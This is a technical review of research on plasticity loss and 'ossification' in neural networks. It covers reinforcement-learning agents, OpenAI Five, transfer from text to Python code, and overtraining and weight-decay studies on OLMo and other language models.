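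In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) trained PPO agents to collect blue jewels and avoid red ones in small mazes. Training ran for ten rounds, with 100 mazes at a time. Between rounds, they either shuffled the input pixels, replaced the old mazes with new ones, or added new mazes to the old ones. They compared an agent that carried its weights forward with one that started each round from random weights.

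They call plasticity loss pervasive in this setting, but the maze statistics support that claim only weakly. The agent that carried its weights forward did significantly worse only when the pixels were shuffled (p = 0.04 on training mazes). When the mazes were replaced, the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.47). When mazes were added, the agent did slightly better on the training mazes, though not significantly. Each condition had only five runs, so the tests could have missed a real effect. In CoinRun, a more complex platform game, they report a gap in all three conditions. In the mazes, though, the clearest damage came from shuffling the pixels, the change least like anything in RL on a language model.

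Several remedies for plasticity loss in value-learning agents didn't carry over to PPO. CReLU failed on the shuffled pixels, and adding a fresh final layer beside the old one did worse than doing nothing. Layer normalisation combined with "soft shrink and perturb" worked best. After every update, soft shrink and perturb multiplies each weight by 1 − β and adds β times a new random weight, with β = 10⁻⁶. At that rate, a weight that no gradient maintains loses half its original value in about 690,000 updates. In a pretrained model, soft shrink and perturb would have the same drawback as continual backpropagation.

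Regenerative regularisation, which also worked, penalises movement of the weights away from their initial values. Those values were random in these agents, but in RL on a language model they would be the pretrained weights, so the penalty would keep the model close to its pretrained state. Juliani and Ash didn't test this case, and it isn't clear that the penalty would still help a network learn if the pretrained weights were themselves the problem.

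Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) showed in *No Representation, No Trust* that PPO can break down even when the task stays the same. They trained each agent on a single task, using six Atari games and four simulated bodies, and made more passes over each batch to strengthen the effect of the agent's own shifting data. The effective rank of the policy network's features fell in five of the six games. Performance collapsed in three games and on three of the four bodies, and extra passes made the collapse happen sooner.

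In the collapsed agents, every unit in the last hidden layer was dead, so the policy's output was a constant that gave nearly equal probability to every action, whatever was on the screen. The one-unit network fails in the same way on a smaller scale. PPO's limit on policy change didn't prevent the collapse. It only stops an example from contributing to the update once the policy has changed too much on that example. Updates from other examples can still push the policy further on it, and this happens more easily when the network represents different situations in almost the same way.

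In some PPO agents, the problem starts at the output, when the distribution of possible actions narrows. Robots often choose a movement at random from a bell curve, with a mean μ set by the network and a spread σ that training also adjusts. The log-probability of a movement *a* is −(*a* − μ)²/2σ² plus a term without μ, so its gradient with respect to μ is (*a* − μ)/σ². Since *a* is typically about σ away from μ, the gradient is about 1/σ in size, and the curvature grows like 1/σ². Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, prove versions of these scaling results for PPO's full objective and find that σ significantly affects plasticity loss. If σ falls from 0.5 to 0.05 as the agent grows more certain, gradients become ten times larger and the largest safe learning rate becomes a hundred times smaller.

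This cause probably doesn't carry over to language models, which choose from a list of tokens. The gradient of a chosen token's log-probability with respect to that token's score is 1 − *p*, where *p* is its probability, so it never exceeds one and shrinks as the model becomes certain. Grieco and colleagues also say that researchers have not agreed on what causes plasticity loss. The PPO results are consistent with that, since the collapsed Atari agents chose almost at random, while Grieco and colleagues' account starts with a policy that is too certain.

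### OpenAI Five and its rerun

The largest experiment of this kind was partly unplanned. In 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2. OpenAI had trained its network of about 159 million weights with PPO over ten months, while the game, the network and the training settings kept changing (Berner et al., 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Instead of starting again each time, the team performed "surgery" on the network more than twenty times, changing its shape while preserving its behaviour as far as possible.

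Afterwards they trained a second agent, Rerun, from random weights, using the final version of everything.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point for the final setup | Weights carried through over twenty surgeries | Random weights |
| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | 770 ± 50 | 150 ± 5 |
| Result between the two | Under 2% of games won | Over 98% of games won |

Rerun used about a fifth of the compute and was still improving when Berner and colleagues stopped it. They conclude that the modified model levelled off at a lower skill than the one trained from scratch could reach, and they leave the problem of continuing long training runs without this limit on skill to future work. They also defend surgery, because without it they would have had to restart after every change, and Rerun's settings came from ten months of experiments.

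The result looks like ossification, but other differences between the runs could also explain it. Rerun had the final game version throughout, whereas Five got its last major update eight days before the championship match. Some of Five's compute also went to experiments with settings that turned out to be poor. Separating these explanations would require continuing to train Five's final weights with Rerun's settings and an equal amount of compute, then comparing the two. If Five still lost, that would be strong evidence that its history had made it harder to train.

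OpenAI Five's style of play gives a hint about retention. Early on it favoured large group fights, and later it played more like human professionals while keeping many of its early characteristics. The network may have retained these habits from early training, or group fights may have remained a good way to earn the reward, which stayed much the same throughout.

The Dota team also found, in small early runs, that using each piece of data two or three times instead of once halved the speed of learning, and that using it eight times might prevent competent play altogether. They attributed this to overfitting. The result is consistent with the damage that repeated updates caused in SAC, DQN and the smaller PPO agents, though the Dota system was far larger than any of those.

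### Bigger networks

Sokar and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the width of DQN's layers, which should help if plasticity loss comes from running out of spare neurons. The wider networks did at most slightly better, even though the share of dormant neurons hardly changed and the widest network therefore had roughly four times as many working neurons. All the wider networks did much worse than the original-size network with ReDo. With ReDo, performance tended to improve with size.

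Later designs got better results from larger networks by adding techniques that keep them trainable. SimBa (2024) uses layer normalisation and connections that skip layers, and rescales the agent's inputs. BRO (2024) combines a much larger value network with layer normalisation, weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) and periodic full resets. SimBaV2 (2025) rescales the weights to a fixed length after every update, which prevents the weight growth that slows learning in normalised layers.

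Larger networks did perform better, but with the help of other design changes. There is still room for improvement, as Wu and colleagues report that favouring recent experience raised the scores of SAC agents that already used SimBa. Language models already have normalisation throughout, and developers usually train them with weight decay, so the later designs are a better guide to them than DQN's plain network. The PPO agents that collapsed in Moalla and colleagues' work had no normalisation layers.

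### What differs in a pretrained language model

All of these agents began with random weights and had to learn their features from their own poor early play. A language model starts RL with features learned from a large, varied corpus, so a bad first batch should do much less harm. But it can't use a full reset, the most reliable cure, because its RL data can't replace that corpus, whereas a game agent can relearn from its replay buffer.

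The value-learning agents were also trained toward changing targets that their own networks computed, which was the main source of dormant neurons in DQN. When a test suite grades a language model's code, the grade doesn't depend on the model's own estimates. But the model's attempts change as it learns, so its training data still change, and a value network trained alongside it with PPO would still have changing targets.

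Most agents also trained on narrow data, either one game or a few games in long separate blocks, which is close to the abrupt switching that did the most harm to image classifiers. RL on a language model can mix many kinds of problem in each batch, and writing code that passes tests has a lot in common with predicting code. Of the game experiments, the cycle through Freeway's modes may be the most similar to RL on a language model, because the tasks were closely related and the agent learned faster each time it returned to a mode.

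## Text-trained models moved to Python code

A language model trained on English text and then on Python code is much closer to a pretrained model undergoing heavy reinforcement learning than a game agent is. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI studied this kind of transfer in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021) and coined the term "ossification".

The researchers trained transformer language models to predict Python code. Some models started from random weights. Others were first trained on 24 billion characters of web pages, Wikipedia and books, or on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages such as C and Java. The researchers varied the model size and the amount of Python over four orders of magnitude, drawing on 22 billion characters from GitHub, and trained each model until its error on unseen Python stopped falling. Both stages trained the model to predict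 the next token, so the second was more like extra pretraining on a new kind of document than like SFT.

### What pretraining is worth in characters of Python

Hernandez and colleagues express the benefit of pretraining as an amount of data. Suppose a pretrained model that trains on 1 million characters of Python ends up as good as a fresh model of the same size that trains on 50 million. Pretraining was then worth 49 million characters. They call this quantity the effective data transferred, *D_T*, and found that a short formula predicts it well when Python is scarce:

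*D_T* = *k* × (*D_F*)^α × *N*^β

*D_F* is the number of Python characters the pretrained model is fine-tuned on, and *N* is its number of weights, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. For the move from text to Python, *k* is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

For a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula's three factors are 19,000, 9.7 and 774, and their product is about 142 million characters. Pretraining therefore adds the equivalent of about 470 characters of Python for each one the model trains on. Hernandez and colleagues read a ratio of about 1,000 off their measured curves for the same case, so the formula can be off by a factor of two. With 300 million characters of Python, the ratio drops to about 1.6. Counting the Python it trains on, the pretrained model then does as well as one trained from scratch on 2.6 times as much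 Python.

The same calculation for other cases gives these values of *D_T*/*D_F*:

| Characters of Python | Model with 1 million weights | Model with 40 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 120 | 470 |
| 300 million | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 10 billion | 0.02 | 0.09 |

Making a model ten times larger increases the benefit of the same pretraining about 2.4 times, roughly as much as training on a hundred times more Python would. When the amount of Python was fixed, models trained from scratch stopped improving beyond a certain size, while larger pretrained models continued to improve. Larger models apparently make more use of what they learned from text, which favours the view that pretrained structure is reused, but the experiment measured only prediction error and didn't examine the models' internals.

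Some of the apparent transfer from text could have come from Python already in the text corpus. The larger pretrained models, before any fine-tuning, predicted Python about as well as if 0.3% of their corpus had been Python. To check, Hernandez and colleagues added that much Python to the corpus. If the corpus had already held 0.3%, the effective amount of Python should have doubled, but it increased 4.5-fold. This implies the original corpus held about 0.09%, which would explain less than a third of the effect and leave the rest to transfer from text.

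Pretraining on the half-code mixture gave the same β, a *k* about eleven times larger and a smaller α of 0.096. According to the formula, the mixture is equivalent to 3.8 times as much extra Python data as plain text when the model trains on 300,000 characters of Python, but its advantage shrinks to 2.1 times at 300 million.

### The smallest models did worse

Every quantity in the formula is positive, so *D_T* can approach zero relative to the data but can never be negative. A negative *D_T* would indicate ossification, because it would mean that pretraining had cancelled out some of the Python data. The researchers fitted the formula only to cases with scarce data, and when they extended their chart to larger datasets, they plotted only the points where *D_T* was positive. The formula therefore can't describe ossification or predict it when extrapolated.

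Hernandez and colleagues define *D(N)* as the amount of Python a model of size *N* needs to get within about 1% of the loss it would reach with unlimited Python. (Loss is the average prediction error, so lower is better.) They treat data as scarce when the dataset is smaller than a tenth of *D(N)*. As the dataset approached *D(N)*, pretraining began to hurt. Models with about 1 million weights did better when trained from scratch once they had more than roughly 100 million characters of Python, although the formula implies that pretraining should have had the effect of doubling their data at that point. Some small pretrained models did worse than models trained from scratch even after training on 10 or 100 times *D(N)*.

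The copied networks that Lyle and colleagues tested only learned more slowly, whereas the text-trained models moved to Python code stopped improving, and did so at a worse level of performance.

How much worse the pretrained models finish is harder to estimate, because near *D(N)* a tiny difference in loss corresponds to an enormous difference in data. Suppose a pretrained model is trained on 100 times *D(N)* and its final loss is 1% worse than a fresh model can reach. Its effective data is then only *D(N)*, as if 99% of its Python training data had been lost, though most users would hardly notice a 1% difference in loss. Hernandez and colleagues warn that the curves nearly overlap in this region, which makes converting loss to effective data unreliable. They also describe the final performance of the affected models as "substantially worse", so the gap was probably larger than measurement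 noise.

The researchers suggest that weights can "saturate" and stop absorbing new information, and compare this with an athlete who takes up a sport late and brings bad habits to it. They also offer a milder explanation, in which pretraining is a bad starting point that the model has trouble leaving. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and the researchers didn't try to reverse ossification. They had tuned their training settings for learning natural language from scratch. They tried other learning rates for fine-tuning only on larger models with small datasets, whereas ossification appeared in small models with large datasets. If the weights in normalised layers had simply grown during pretraining, a higher learning rate might have undone much of the damage, but the study didn't test this.

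Hernandez and colleagues think it is entirely possible that large models would behave differently. Their results don't show whether this is true, because a larger model generally needs more data to reach *D(N)*, and the biggest models may not have been trained on enough Python for ossification to appear. Ossification might disappear in larger models, or it might only appear with larger datasets.

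The study also leaves open whether the findings carry over to RL, where a model can generate as much data as its developer is willing to pay for. RL could therefore make data plentiful, the only condition under which pretraining did harm in these experiments. The models were tested only on Python, so the study doesn't show whether an ossified model could still write English.

### Other starts that were worse than random

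Text and Python are very different, but earlier training can hurt a network even when the new data is of the same kind. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained image classifiers on half of a dataset until they had learned it, then on the whole dataset. They compared these "warm-started" networks with networks trained on the whole dataset from the start. On CIFAR-10, an 18-layer network trained with Adam classified 78.0% of unseen images correctly when trained from scratch and 74.4% when warm-started. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 41.4% and 35.0%. On an easier dataset of house numbers, there was almost no difference.

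In Ash and Adams's main comparison, the warm-started networks fitted their training pictures as well as the freshly initialized ones but did worse on new pictures. They had therefore not lost the ability to learn, as the Alien-playing agent had. Logistic regression, a linear model whose error surface has no separate valleys to get caught in, suffered no significant harm. A few passes through the first half of the data caused some damage, so gradual wear on the network is an unlikely explanation.

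Ash and Adams then tried several batch sizes and learning rates in each round of training to close the gap. Some warm-started networks matched fresh ones, but they took about as long to train, and their final weights correlated little with their starting weights. Across the settings, networks that stayed closer to their starting weights tended to do worse.

This result gives some support to the survival argument. The networks with the warm-start problem had kept more of their old weights, while those that recovered had largely lost them. But this is only a correlation, and a high learning rate could both move the weights further and improve performance. Similar weights also don't guarantee similar functions, as the one-unit network showed.

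Ash and Adams's remedy was the original "shrink and perturb", in which they shrank the weights and added noise once before each new round of training. Juliani and Ash later used a gentler version for their game agents. In a simple network with max(0, ·) units and no offsets or normalisation, shrinking every weight by the same positive factor makes the network less confident but doesn't change how it ranks the possible answers. Ash and Adams found that in an ordinary warm start, new pictures produce much larger gradients than familiar ones. Their method evens out that difference, and the network still learns faster than a fresh one.

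*Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) adds that networks lose the ability to fit training data mainly when they are small and have trained for a long time, and that modern warm-started networks can generally still fit their training data but have difficulty with unseen data. Training on altered copies of the pictures (cropped, for example) brings a warm-started network up to about the level of a fresh one trained without them, but a fresh network trained with them is still better. Adding shrink and perturb along with L2 regularisation narrows the gap.

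The content of the early data also matters. Achille and colleagues, in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017), trained networks on blurred pictures first and found lasting damage after switching to sharp ones. Starting with white noise did much less harm. Their explanation is that a network trained on blurred pictures wrongly learns that pictures have no fine detail, while noise teaches it nothing that it later has to unlearn. The damage also occurred with a constant learning rate, so it did not depend on the learning rate having shrunk before the sharp pictures arrived.

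Achille and colleagues also tracked the Fisher information of the weights, which measures how strongly small changes in the weights affect the network's outputs. It correlated strongly with how vulnerable the network was to blur at each stage. Networks that had trained on blurred pictures ended up with more information in their weights than normal ones, because they had to memorise labels case by case. Training on text might do something similar to a tiny model that later learns Python, since text is similar enough to code to teach habits that only partly apply. This is a guess, and the large benefit of text when Python is scarce seems to count against it.

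Ossification has also come up in chemistry. In *Uncovering Neural Scaling Laws in Molecular Representation Learning*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GraphMAE, a network that learns by filling in hidden atom types in molecules, to predict molecular properties. They used between 1% and 100% of each of three datasets and averaged five runs for each amount. The pretrained network started ahead of one trained from scratch but gained less from each increase in data. On one dataset, PCBA, it fell behind beyond about 40,000 molecules.

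Chen and colleagues, citing Hernandez and colleagues, suggest that pretraining had "frozen" the weights. But they measured accuracy, and we'd expect accuracy to rise more slowly in any network that already knows part of the task. Only the crossing on PCBA needs another explanation, and frozen weights are one of several possibilities. The network was also small, with five layers of 300 units.

### Larger models and new languages

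Later work on transfer in language models doesn't always include the comparison that ossification needs. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion weights from 15 points in its pretraining, on material ranging from mathematics papers to the genome of a house cat. He fitted the loss with

*L* = (*A* × *p*^−α + *G*) × *f*^−β + *E*

where *p* is the number of pretraining steps, *f* is the amount of fine-tuning data and *E* is the loss that no amount of data removes. The "transfer gap" *G* measures what pretraining can't supply even if it goes on for ever. For a set of invented biographies *G* was 2.57, while the pretraining term had shrunk to about 0.05 by the end of the model's 143,000 steps. More pretraining would barely have helped there, and more biographies would have helped a lot.

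Barnett's fine-tuning sets held between 10 and 1,100 tokens, and he trained no models from scratch, so his results can't show whether ossification occurred. In his fitted formula, more pretraining always lowers the loss slightly, so it can't account for the overtraining that *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports in OLMo-1B, where extended pretraining made the model worse after fine-tuning.

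For translation, *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) compares pretrained models with freshly initialized ones and reports little or no benefit from pretraining when the fine-tuning set is large. The two roughly tied in that range, so pretraining was redundant rather than harmful. Pretrained models that could no longer adapt would have done worse than the fresh ones.

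Ossification, as Hernandez and colleagues defined it, reappeared in *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025), a study of many languages. Its models had 2 billion weights, about two thousand times as many as the ones that ossified on Python. Each was trained on a single language, starting either from random weights or from a saved model that had trained on a broad mixture of languages. The models with the multilingual start were better at first in all eight languages shown, but the models that started from random weights overtook them after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language.

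From runs at several sizes, Longpre and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach the crossing is about 1.1 million × *N*^1.65 operations. Training takes about 6 × *N* operations per token, so dividing gives the number of tokens:

*D* ≈ 186,000 × *N*^0.65

For a model with 2 billion weights, this puts the crossing at about 206 billion tokens, which is within the measured range. The paper also prints a coefficient about nine times larger beside its chart, but that would put the crossing at nearly 2 trillion tokens, so it looks like a mistake. A model with ten times as many weights would cross after about 4.5 times as many tokens. If the trend holds, larger models ossify later but still ossify, which is the possibility that Hernandez and colleagues' data couldn't rule out.

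Longpre and colleagues offer no hypothesis for the crossing. It may come partly from their setup, since their formula ignores repeated data, and languages with little text on the web would have to repeat the same pages many times to reach such totals. They also warn that a different multilingual starting model, or one trained for longer, would move the crossing. They say they trained their own starting model on 1 billion tokens. If that figure is right, it is less than 1% of the tokens the models trained on afterwards, and long pretraining can't be the cause. Brief early training could still leave a model in a poor region of parameter space, as a few passes over half the images did for Ash and Adams.

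*Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation* (2024) reports a more encouraging result for Swallow, a family of models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights that were pretrained further on Japanese. Their average score on Japanese tests rose at every check, roughly every 20 billion tokens, and was still rising at about 100 billion, although the first 20 billion brought the largest gain. They also scored 8.4 to 17.4 points higher than models that Japanese developers had trained from scratch.

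Those rival models came from other developers and differed in size, so the lead doesn't isolate the effect of starting from a pretrained model. Swallow was also trained on too little Japanese text to expect a model trained from scratch to overtake it. Longpre and colleagues' formula, extrapolated well past the sizes they used to fit it, puts that point at about 470 billion tokens for a model with 7 billion weights and about 2 trillion for one with 70 billion. Swallow had seen roughly a fifth of that amount at the smaller size and a twentieth at the larger. Its steady gains show that large pretrained models can keep learning through 100 billion tokens of a new language, but a fresh model of the same size might still have overtaken them with several times as much Japanese.

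## OLMo-1B: more pretraining, worse results after fine-tuning

Hernandez and colleagues compared pretrained models with models trained from scratch. A developer who already plans to pretrain has to decide instead when to stop. OLMo-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights, is useful for studying this because its developers released copies saved throughout pretraining.

Jacob Springer, Sachin Goyal and colleagues took six of these copies for *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, ranging from 0.04 trillion to 3.1 trillion tokens of pretraining. They gave each one SFT on the same example answers, then tested it on AlpacaEval and on standard benchmarks of general ability, such as ARC (science questions) and PIQA (common sense about physical objects). AlpacaEval measures how well a model follows instructions, the skill that the fine-tuning should teach. In this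 test, a larger model, Llama 3 70B, judges whether an answer beats one from a reference version of OLMo-1B.

Before fine-tuning, more pretraining always meant better benchmark scores. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, a set of 180,000 instructions and responses, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval and about 2% worse on ARC than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It did about as well as the checkpoint pretrained on 1.5 trillion. Springer and colleagues call this "catastrophic overtraining", a strong name for a drop of 2 or 3%. But as with the Python models, a small gap in performance can correspond to a large difference in the amount of data.

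"Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune" places the start of the decline at around 2.5 trillion tokens, but this figure is rough because the study had no checkpoint between 2.4 and 3.1 trillion. Averaging three fine-tuning runs per checkpoint reduces the effect of chance in fine-tuning, but all six checkpoints come from a single pretraining run.

The AlpacaEval result meets the definition of plasticity loss, since the longer-trained model did worse on the new task after the same fine-tuning. But a good answer also depends on general knowledge and reasoning, so a model might learn to follow instructions well and still score lower because fine-tuning damaged those abilities. The drop on ARC suggests that at least some of this damage occurred.

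A second kind of fine-tuning, which taught the copies to answer questions about pictures, separates learning from retention more cleanly. Longer pretraining kept improving their scores on picture tests, which measure the new skill, but lowered their scores on PIQA, which measures an old one.

The effect did not appear in OLMo models with 7 billion weights trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But those models had trained on only about 430 tokens per weight, while OLMo-1B had trained on about 2,500 when its decline began. (An influential estimate of the most efficient ratio for pretraining is about 20.) The larger models may not have trained for long enough to show the effect, and a later scaling law reportedly predicts both results.

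### Random noise of a fixed size

Copies of a model saved at different points in one pretraining run differ in learning rate as well as in number of tokens, because developers usually lower the learning rate as pretraining goes on. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models with 15, 30 and 90 million weights on between 4 and 128 billion tokens of web text, and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. For the 30-million-weight model, that is about 130 to 4,300 tokens per weight.

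They then added random noise to the finished models' weights. They scaled the noise in each layer to the size of that layer's weights before any training, so models of the same size received the same amount of noise regardless of how long they had been pretrained. Then they measured perplexity on unseen web text. Perplexity is exp(loss), and a value of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

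The same noise raised perplexity more in models with more pretraining, which the researchers call progressive sensitivity. Some invented numbers show how this produces a U-shaped curve:

| Pretraining tokens | Perplexity before noise | Increase from noise | Perplexity after noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 30 | 1 | 31 |
| 16 billion | 26 | 2 | 28 |
| 32 billion | 23 | 4 | 27 |
| 64 billion | 21 | 8 | 29 |
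| 128 billion | 20 | 16 | 36 |

The undisturbed model improves all the way down the table, but by less each time, while the damage grows by more each time. Going from 16 to 32 billion tokens gains 3 points and adds 2 points of damage, so the result still improves. The next doubling gains 2 points and adds 4 points of damage, so the result gets worse. If stronger noise doubled all the damage, the best result would come at 16 billion tokens instead of 32 billion. In the real experiments, stronger noise also moved the turning point to shorter pretraining.

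Sharper curvature, one of the candidate causes of plasticity loss in the image classifiers, explains part of this. For very small noise, the expected increase in loss is half the sum of the curvatures in all directions, multiplied by the square of the noise's size. That formula worked for small noise in these models, but with larger noise the loss was much higher than it predicts, so the models were more fragile than their curvature alone would suggest.

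### Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate

Unlike random noise, fine-tuning moves the weights in directions that help with a new task, so it might do less harm. To test this, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned the small models on ten datasets, including mathematics problems, Python code and film reviews. They used the learning rate to control the size of the change. The measured distance the weights moved was roughly proportional to the learning rate and hardly depended on the length of pretraining.

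When fine-tuned at the same learning rate, models with more pretraining lost more of their ability to predict web text. With large enough learning rates, perplexity on web text after fine-tuning followed the U-shaped curve, and perplexity on the new task sometimes did too.

In practice, developers choose the learning rate that works best on the new task. The researchers' main results with that choice cover six of the datasets. Longer pretraining eventually led to worse predictions of web text after fine-tuning on four of them, but it led to worse results on the new task itself on only two, which tested whether one sentence follows from another and how well the model sorts questions by type. So the evidence that longer pretraining makes old abilities fragile is stronger than the evidence that it reduces the ability to learn.

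Smaller steps can protect old abilities, but the researchers found that they sometimes leave the model worse at the new task. The overall result depends on how the best learning rate changes with longer pretraining. If it falls quickly, the model can keep improving at both the old and new tasks. If it falls slowly, the new task may benefit while old abilities suffer. If it stays the same, both eventually get worse.

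### The proof for a linear network

Springer and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a two-layer network with no max(0, ·) step, *y* = *W*₁*W*₂*x*, that is pretrained to reproduce a fixed linear map. Such a map breaks down into independent patterns of different strengths. Earlier theoretical work showed that a network like this, starting from very small weights, learns the patterns one at a time, strongest first, so it learns more of them with more pretraining.

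The fine-tuning task uses the same patterns, but a pattern with strength *s* in pretraining has strength *t* in fine-tuning. The error on either task is the sum, over all patterns, of the squared difference between the network's strength and the correct one. Fine-tuning changes the strength of every learned pattern from *s* to *t*. It leaves the others at zero, because in this network a pattern at zero receives no gradient.

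The error on the pretraining task after fine-tuning therefore includes *s*² for a pattern that the network never learned and (*t* − *s*)² for one that it did. Learning the pattern in pretraining changes the final error by

(*t* − *s*)² − *s*² = *t*(*t* − 2*s*),

which is positive whenever *t* is more than twice *s*. With *s* = 1 and *t* = 3, the network ends with an error of 4 on a pattern it learned, and would have had an error of only 1 if it had stopped pretraining before learning it. With *t* = 1.5 the errors are 0.25 and 1, so the extra pretraining still helps.

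The theorem assumes that, beyond some point, every remaining pattern matters much more in fine-tuning than in pretraining (the proof uses *t* > 4*s*, which leaves room for approximation errors). It also assumes small learning rates, large batches and enough steps for fine-tuning to nearly finish. Under those conditions, all pretraining beyond that point makes the fine-tuned network worse at its original task. Springer and colleagues call this inevitable, but it is inevitable only because of the assumed mismatch, which they did not measure in real language models and fine-tuning tasks.

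They also analyse a penalty of strength λ on moving away from the pretrained network, under which a pattern ends up at (*t* + λ*s*)/(1 + λ). In the example with *s* = 1 and *t* = 3, setting λ = 3 leaves it at 1.5. The error falls from 4 to 0.25 on the old task but rises from 0 to 2.25 on the new one.

The linear network doesn't lose plasticity. Fine-tuning can only adjust patterns that pretraining established, so without the penalty, longer pretraining always lowers the final error on the new task. The network learns the new task better but forgets more of what it learned in pretraining, much as OLMo-1B did when it learned to answer questions about pictures.

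### Fragile abilities are close to the opposite of persistent ones

In these experiments, longer pretraining made a network's functions easier to change. Weight changes of the same size did more damage to the abilities of the model that had trained for longer. This undercuts the survival argument, which relies on long pretraining making a network hard to change. If RL moved the weights of two models equally far, we should expect the one with more pretraining to lose more of what it had learned.

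Springer and colleagues leave RL to future work, so their results don't show how far it moves the weights. If RL changes the weights only slightly, pretrained abilities could survive even in a very fragile model. But they would survive because the changes were small, and a developer can choose to make larger ones. Small changes might also limit how much the model learns.

Fragility also doesn't show that later training replaces pretrained mechanisms. OLMo-1B's benchmark scores fell by a few percent, so most of what it had learned still worked after fine-tuning. Perplexity and benchmark scores measure how much ability a model retains, but they don't identify the mechanism behind it, and a damaged mechanism can still produce the behaviour.

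### A second look at OLMo-1B

A separate group reproduced the decline. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, fine-tuned OLMo-1B copies from different points in pretraining on two instruction datasets. With ordinary fine-tuning, copies with more pretraining again ended up worse. The researchers then made the switch between the two kinds of training gradual. They trained on

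(1 − α) × (pretraining loss) + α × (fine-tuning loss)

and raised α steadily from 0 to 1, after which training continued on the fine-tuning data alone. With this change, performance held steady or improved with longer pretraining, and the best result on one of the datasets came from the very last copy. Mixing a fixed share of pretraining text into the fine-tuning data throughout also helped.

This agrees with Liu and Mou's finding that networks lose less plasticity when a task changes gradually. It also means that the overtrained copy could still get good results, and that the damage depended partly on how fine-tuning began. Both remedies work by continuing to train the model on its old task for a while, so they don't provide evidence that pretrained abilities would survive without that support. Patil and colleagues also tested RL, but on simulated robots, not language models.

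### Learning-rate decay as the cause

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, agree that forgetting gets worse during pretraining, but they attribute this mainly to the falling learning rate rather than the number of tokens. In many networks, the sharpest curvature rises during training until it reaches about 2 divided by the learning rate, the limit above which gradient descent overshoots. Lowering the learning rate tenfold raises this limit tenfold, so the network can settle in a much sharper region. Fine-tuning then starts in that region, where an ordinary step has larger effects.

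The best evidence comes from two models with an unusual training schedule, SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B. Their developers held the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only near the end. Both models' sensitivity stayed flat during the constant phase, even as they trained on more tokens, then rose steeply when the learning rate fell. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

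Rofin and colleagues could not compute the true curvature of such large models, so they added random noise to the weights and measured how much the predictions changed. Springer and colleagues used a similar test. The two groups therefore largely agree on the symptom but disagree about its cause.

The small models in the earlier experiments don't separate the effect of more tokens from the effect of a falling learning rate. They all finished at a learning rate of zero, and the ones trained on more tokens were still more fragile, but a longer run also spends longer at low learning rates. The last tenth of a run on 128 billion tokens covers 12.8 billion tokens, more than an entire run on 8 billion. The models trained on more tokens may have grown sharper because they had more time to do so while the learning rate was low. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.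 A cleaner test would pretrain several copies of a model on the same number of tokens and vary only how far, and for how long, the learning rate falls.

If Rofin and colleagues are right, fragility comes from the training schedule, and developers could reduce it by keeping the learning rate higher or shortening the final phase. They describe later, sharper models as more prone both to learn new features and to forget old ones, which is again the opposite of ossification.

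They also fine-tuned four models with about a billion weights each, at several learning rates, and compared the runs at points where they fitted the training examples equally well. The models trained at lower learning rates had kept more of their general abilities, and their internal representations had moved less from those of the base model. So a low learning rate doesn't always mean learning less in order to forget less, at least when a developer can train for more steps. The runs were matched only on training loss, so the models could have differed in how well they followed new instructions. Rofin and colleagues give no advice on balancing that against forgetting.

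### Weight decay and later learning

Developers choose both the learning rate and how strongly weight decay shrinks the weights, and both settings matter. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and the usual weight decay of 0.1, a weight that no gradient maintains loses half its value in about 23,000 steps. With a weight decay of 1.0, this takes about 2,300 steps.

Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models of up to 4 billion weights with different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. These covered reasoning in mathematics and medicine, common sense, and safer answers to harmful requests. Most of the models saw 20 tokens per weight, and one group saw 140. The best settings among those they tried were as follows, with the last column giving the average over six reasoning tasks:

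| Model design and size | Tokens per weight | Best weight decay for pretraining loss | Best weight decay for results after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 0.5 and 1 billion weights | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In the group with 140 tokens per weight, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 0.3 slightly increased the base model's loss, from 2.609 to 2.621, but made the model noticeably better after fine-tuning. Even a weight decay of 1.0, which raised the loss to 2.706, gave better results after fine-tuning than 0.1 did, so choosing the setting by pretraining loss alone would have led to a worse fine-tuned model.

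Han and colleagues measure plasticity by performance after fine-tuning, so a model could score well because it started out better, not because it learned more. That doesn't explain the cases where the base model had a worse pretraining loss, unless the loss misses abilities that matter for the new tasks, which it might. Classifiers trained on the internal activity of high-decay models were better at telling positive reviews from negative ones and at sorting news stories by topic, so those models may have stored useful information in a form that fine-tuning could use more easily.

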